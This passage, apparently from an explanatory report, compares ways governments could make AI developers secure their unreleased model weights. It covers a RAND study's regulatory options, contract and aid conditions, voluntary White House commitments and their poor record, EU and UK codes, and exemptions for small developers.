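Under the strictest option in the RAND study, Congress would create an institute within the Commerce Department to set standards for developers of high-risk models. Its staff would inspect companies and test their defenses by trying to break in. They could order repairs, impose penalties or suspend a company's operations. Mitch and colleagues rate this option highest for security and expect it to burden industry most. Their ratings are judgments informed by past cases, since nobody has tried these options on frontier developers.

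Contract conditions are easier to introduce because the government is a customer and can refuse to buy. They apply only to firms that want its business, and very strict terms could drive some away. In 2024 the Defense Department estimated that an outside assessment under its cybersecurity program would cost a small contractor about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000, excluding the cost of the security controls themselves. A firm with $2 million in annual revenue would spend about 1.7 percent of it a year on assessment, while one with $2 billion would spend about 0.002 percent.

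The government can also attach conditions to aid. Companies that accepted money under the CHIPS Act of 2022 to build American chip factories had to agree not to expand advanced production significantly in China for ten years. The Commerce Department can recover the money from a company that breaks the agreement. Such conditions give the government little leverage over an AI developer that can raise billions from private investors, unless the aid is something investors can't provide, such as intelligence about foreign spies.

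In an industry certification system, developers would agree on standards, hire outside assessors and publish the names of those that passed. Developers know which controls are practical, but they have a reason to keep the standards easy. The electric industry ran a voluntary system for years, and some companies did not fully comply. The industry's standards body then supported a law, passed in 2005, that allowed it to penalize companies that did not comply.

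#### Government help and voluntary promises

Companies cannot handle some threats alone. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. The government has foreign intelligence that no company has, and it runs vetting programs and teams that imitate foreign hackers. The paper suggests giving developers access to all three.

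This help would probably benefit small developers most because they have the least security expertise. But it would reach only developers that accept it, and the RAND researchers expect limited gains overall. Officials could get more from it by attaching a condition. For instance, a developer that receives government threat intelligence could agree to let an outside team test its defenses every year and to share the results privately with a congressional committee.

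Promises without such a condition have a poor record. In July 2023, seven developers promised the Biden White House they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat protections for unreleased weights, and nine more companies later made similar commitments. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 on public evidence that they had kept their promises. The average score for protecting weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies disclosed, so a secretive company with excellent security would also have scored badly. Even so, a promise that outsiders can't check is little more useful to legislators than an evasive letter.

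#### Europe and Britain

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to covering the subjects of the April letters. Its security measures apply to the most capable models. Developers that sign must set a security goal that accounts for both insiders and outside attackers. The code calls for a register of the devices and locations that hold unreleased weights, strict limits on access, and background checks on people who could read or change the weights.

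Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers and, if they break the Act, fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The code lets smaller companies comply more simply, and any signatory can use a different control if it achieves the same aim. This flexibility keeps costs down but makes it harder to compare companies' security.

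Britain relies more on advice. Its AI cyber security code of January 2025 sets out 13 voluntary principles, including keeping track of AI assets and securing the supply chain. The National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic intelligence service MI5, publishes free guidance for young technology companies called Secure Innovation. The guidance covers investors and overseas partners, which the April letters left out. It gives start-ups a starting point, but legislators can't use it to find out whether a start-up has acted on it.

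Britain has binding rules for investors. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone who acquires more than 25 percent of a company doing certain AI work must get government approval first, or the deal has no legal effect. The government does the checking, and the wait may delay money that a small company urgently needs.

#### How to treat small developers

Lawmakers often spare small firms by exempting companies below a certain revenue or number of employees. Such exemptions make more sense for a small shop's payment system than for model weights, because a young developer with few staff and little revenue can train a model worth stealing. Two recipients of the April letters, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, were start-ups. Rules could instead depend on a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it, and public money could help small developers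 pay for the outside test.
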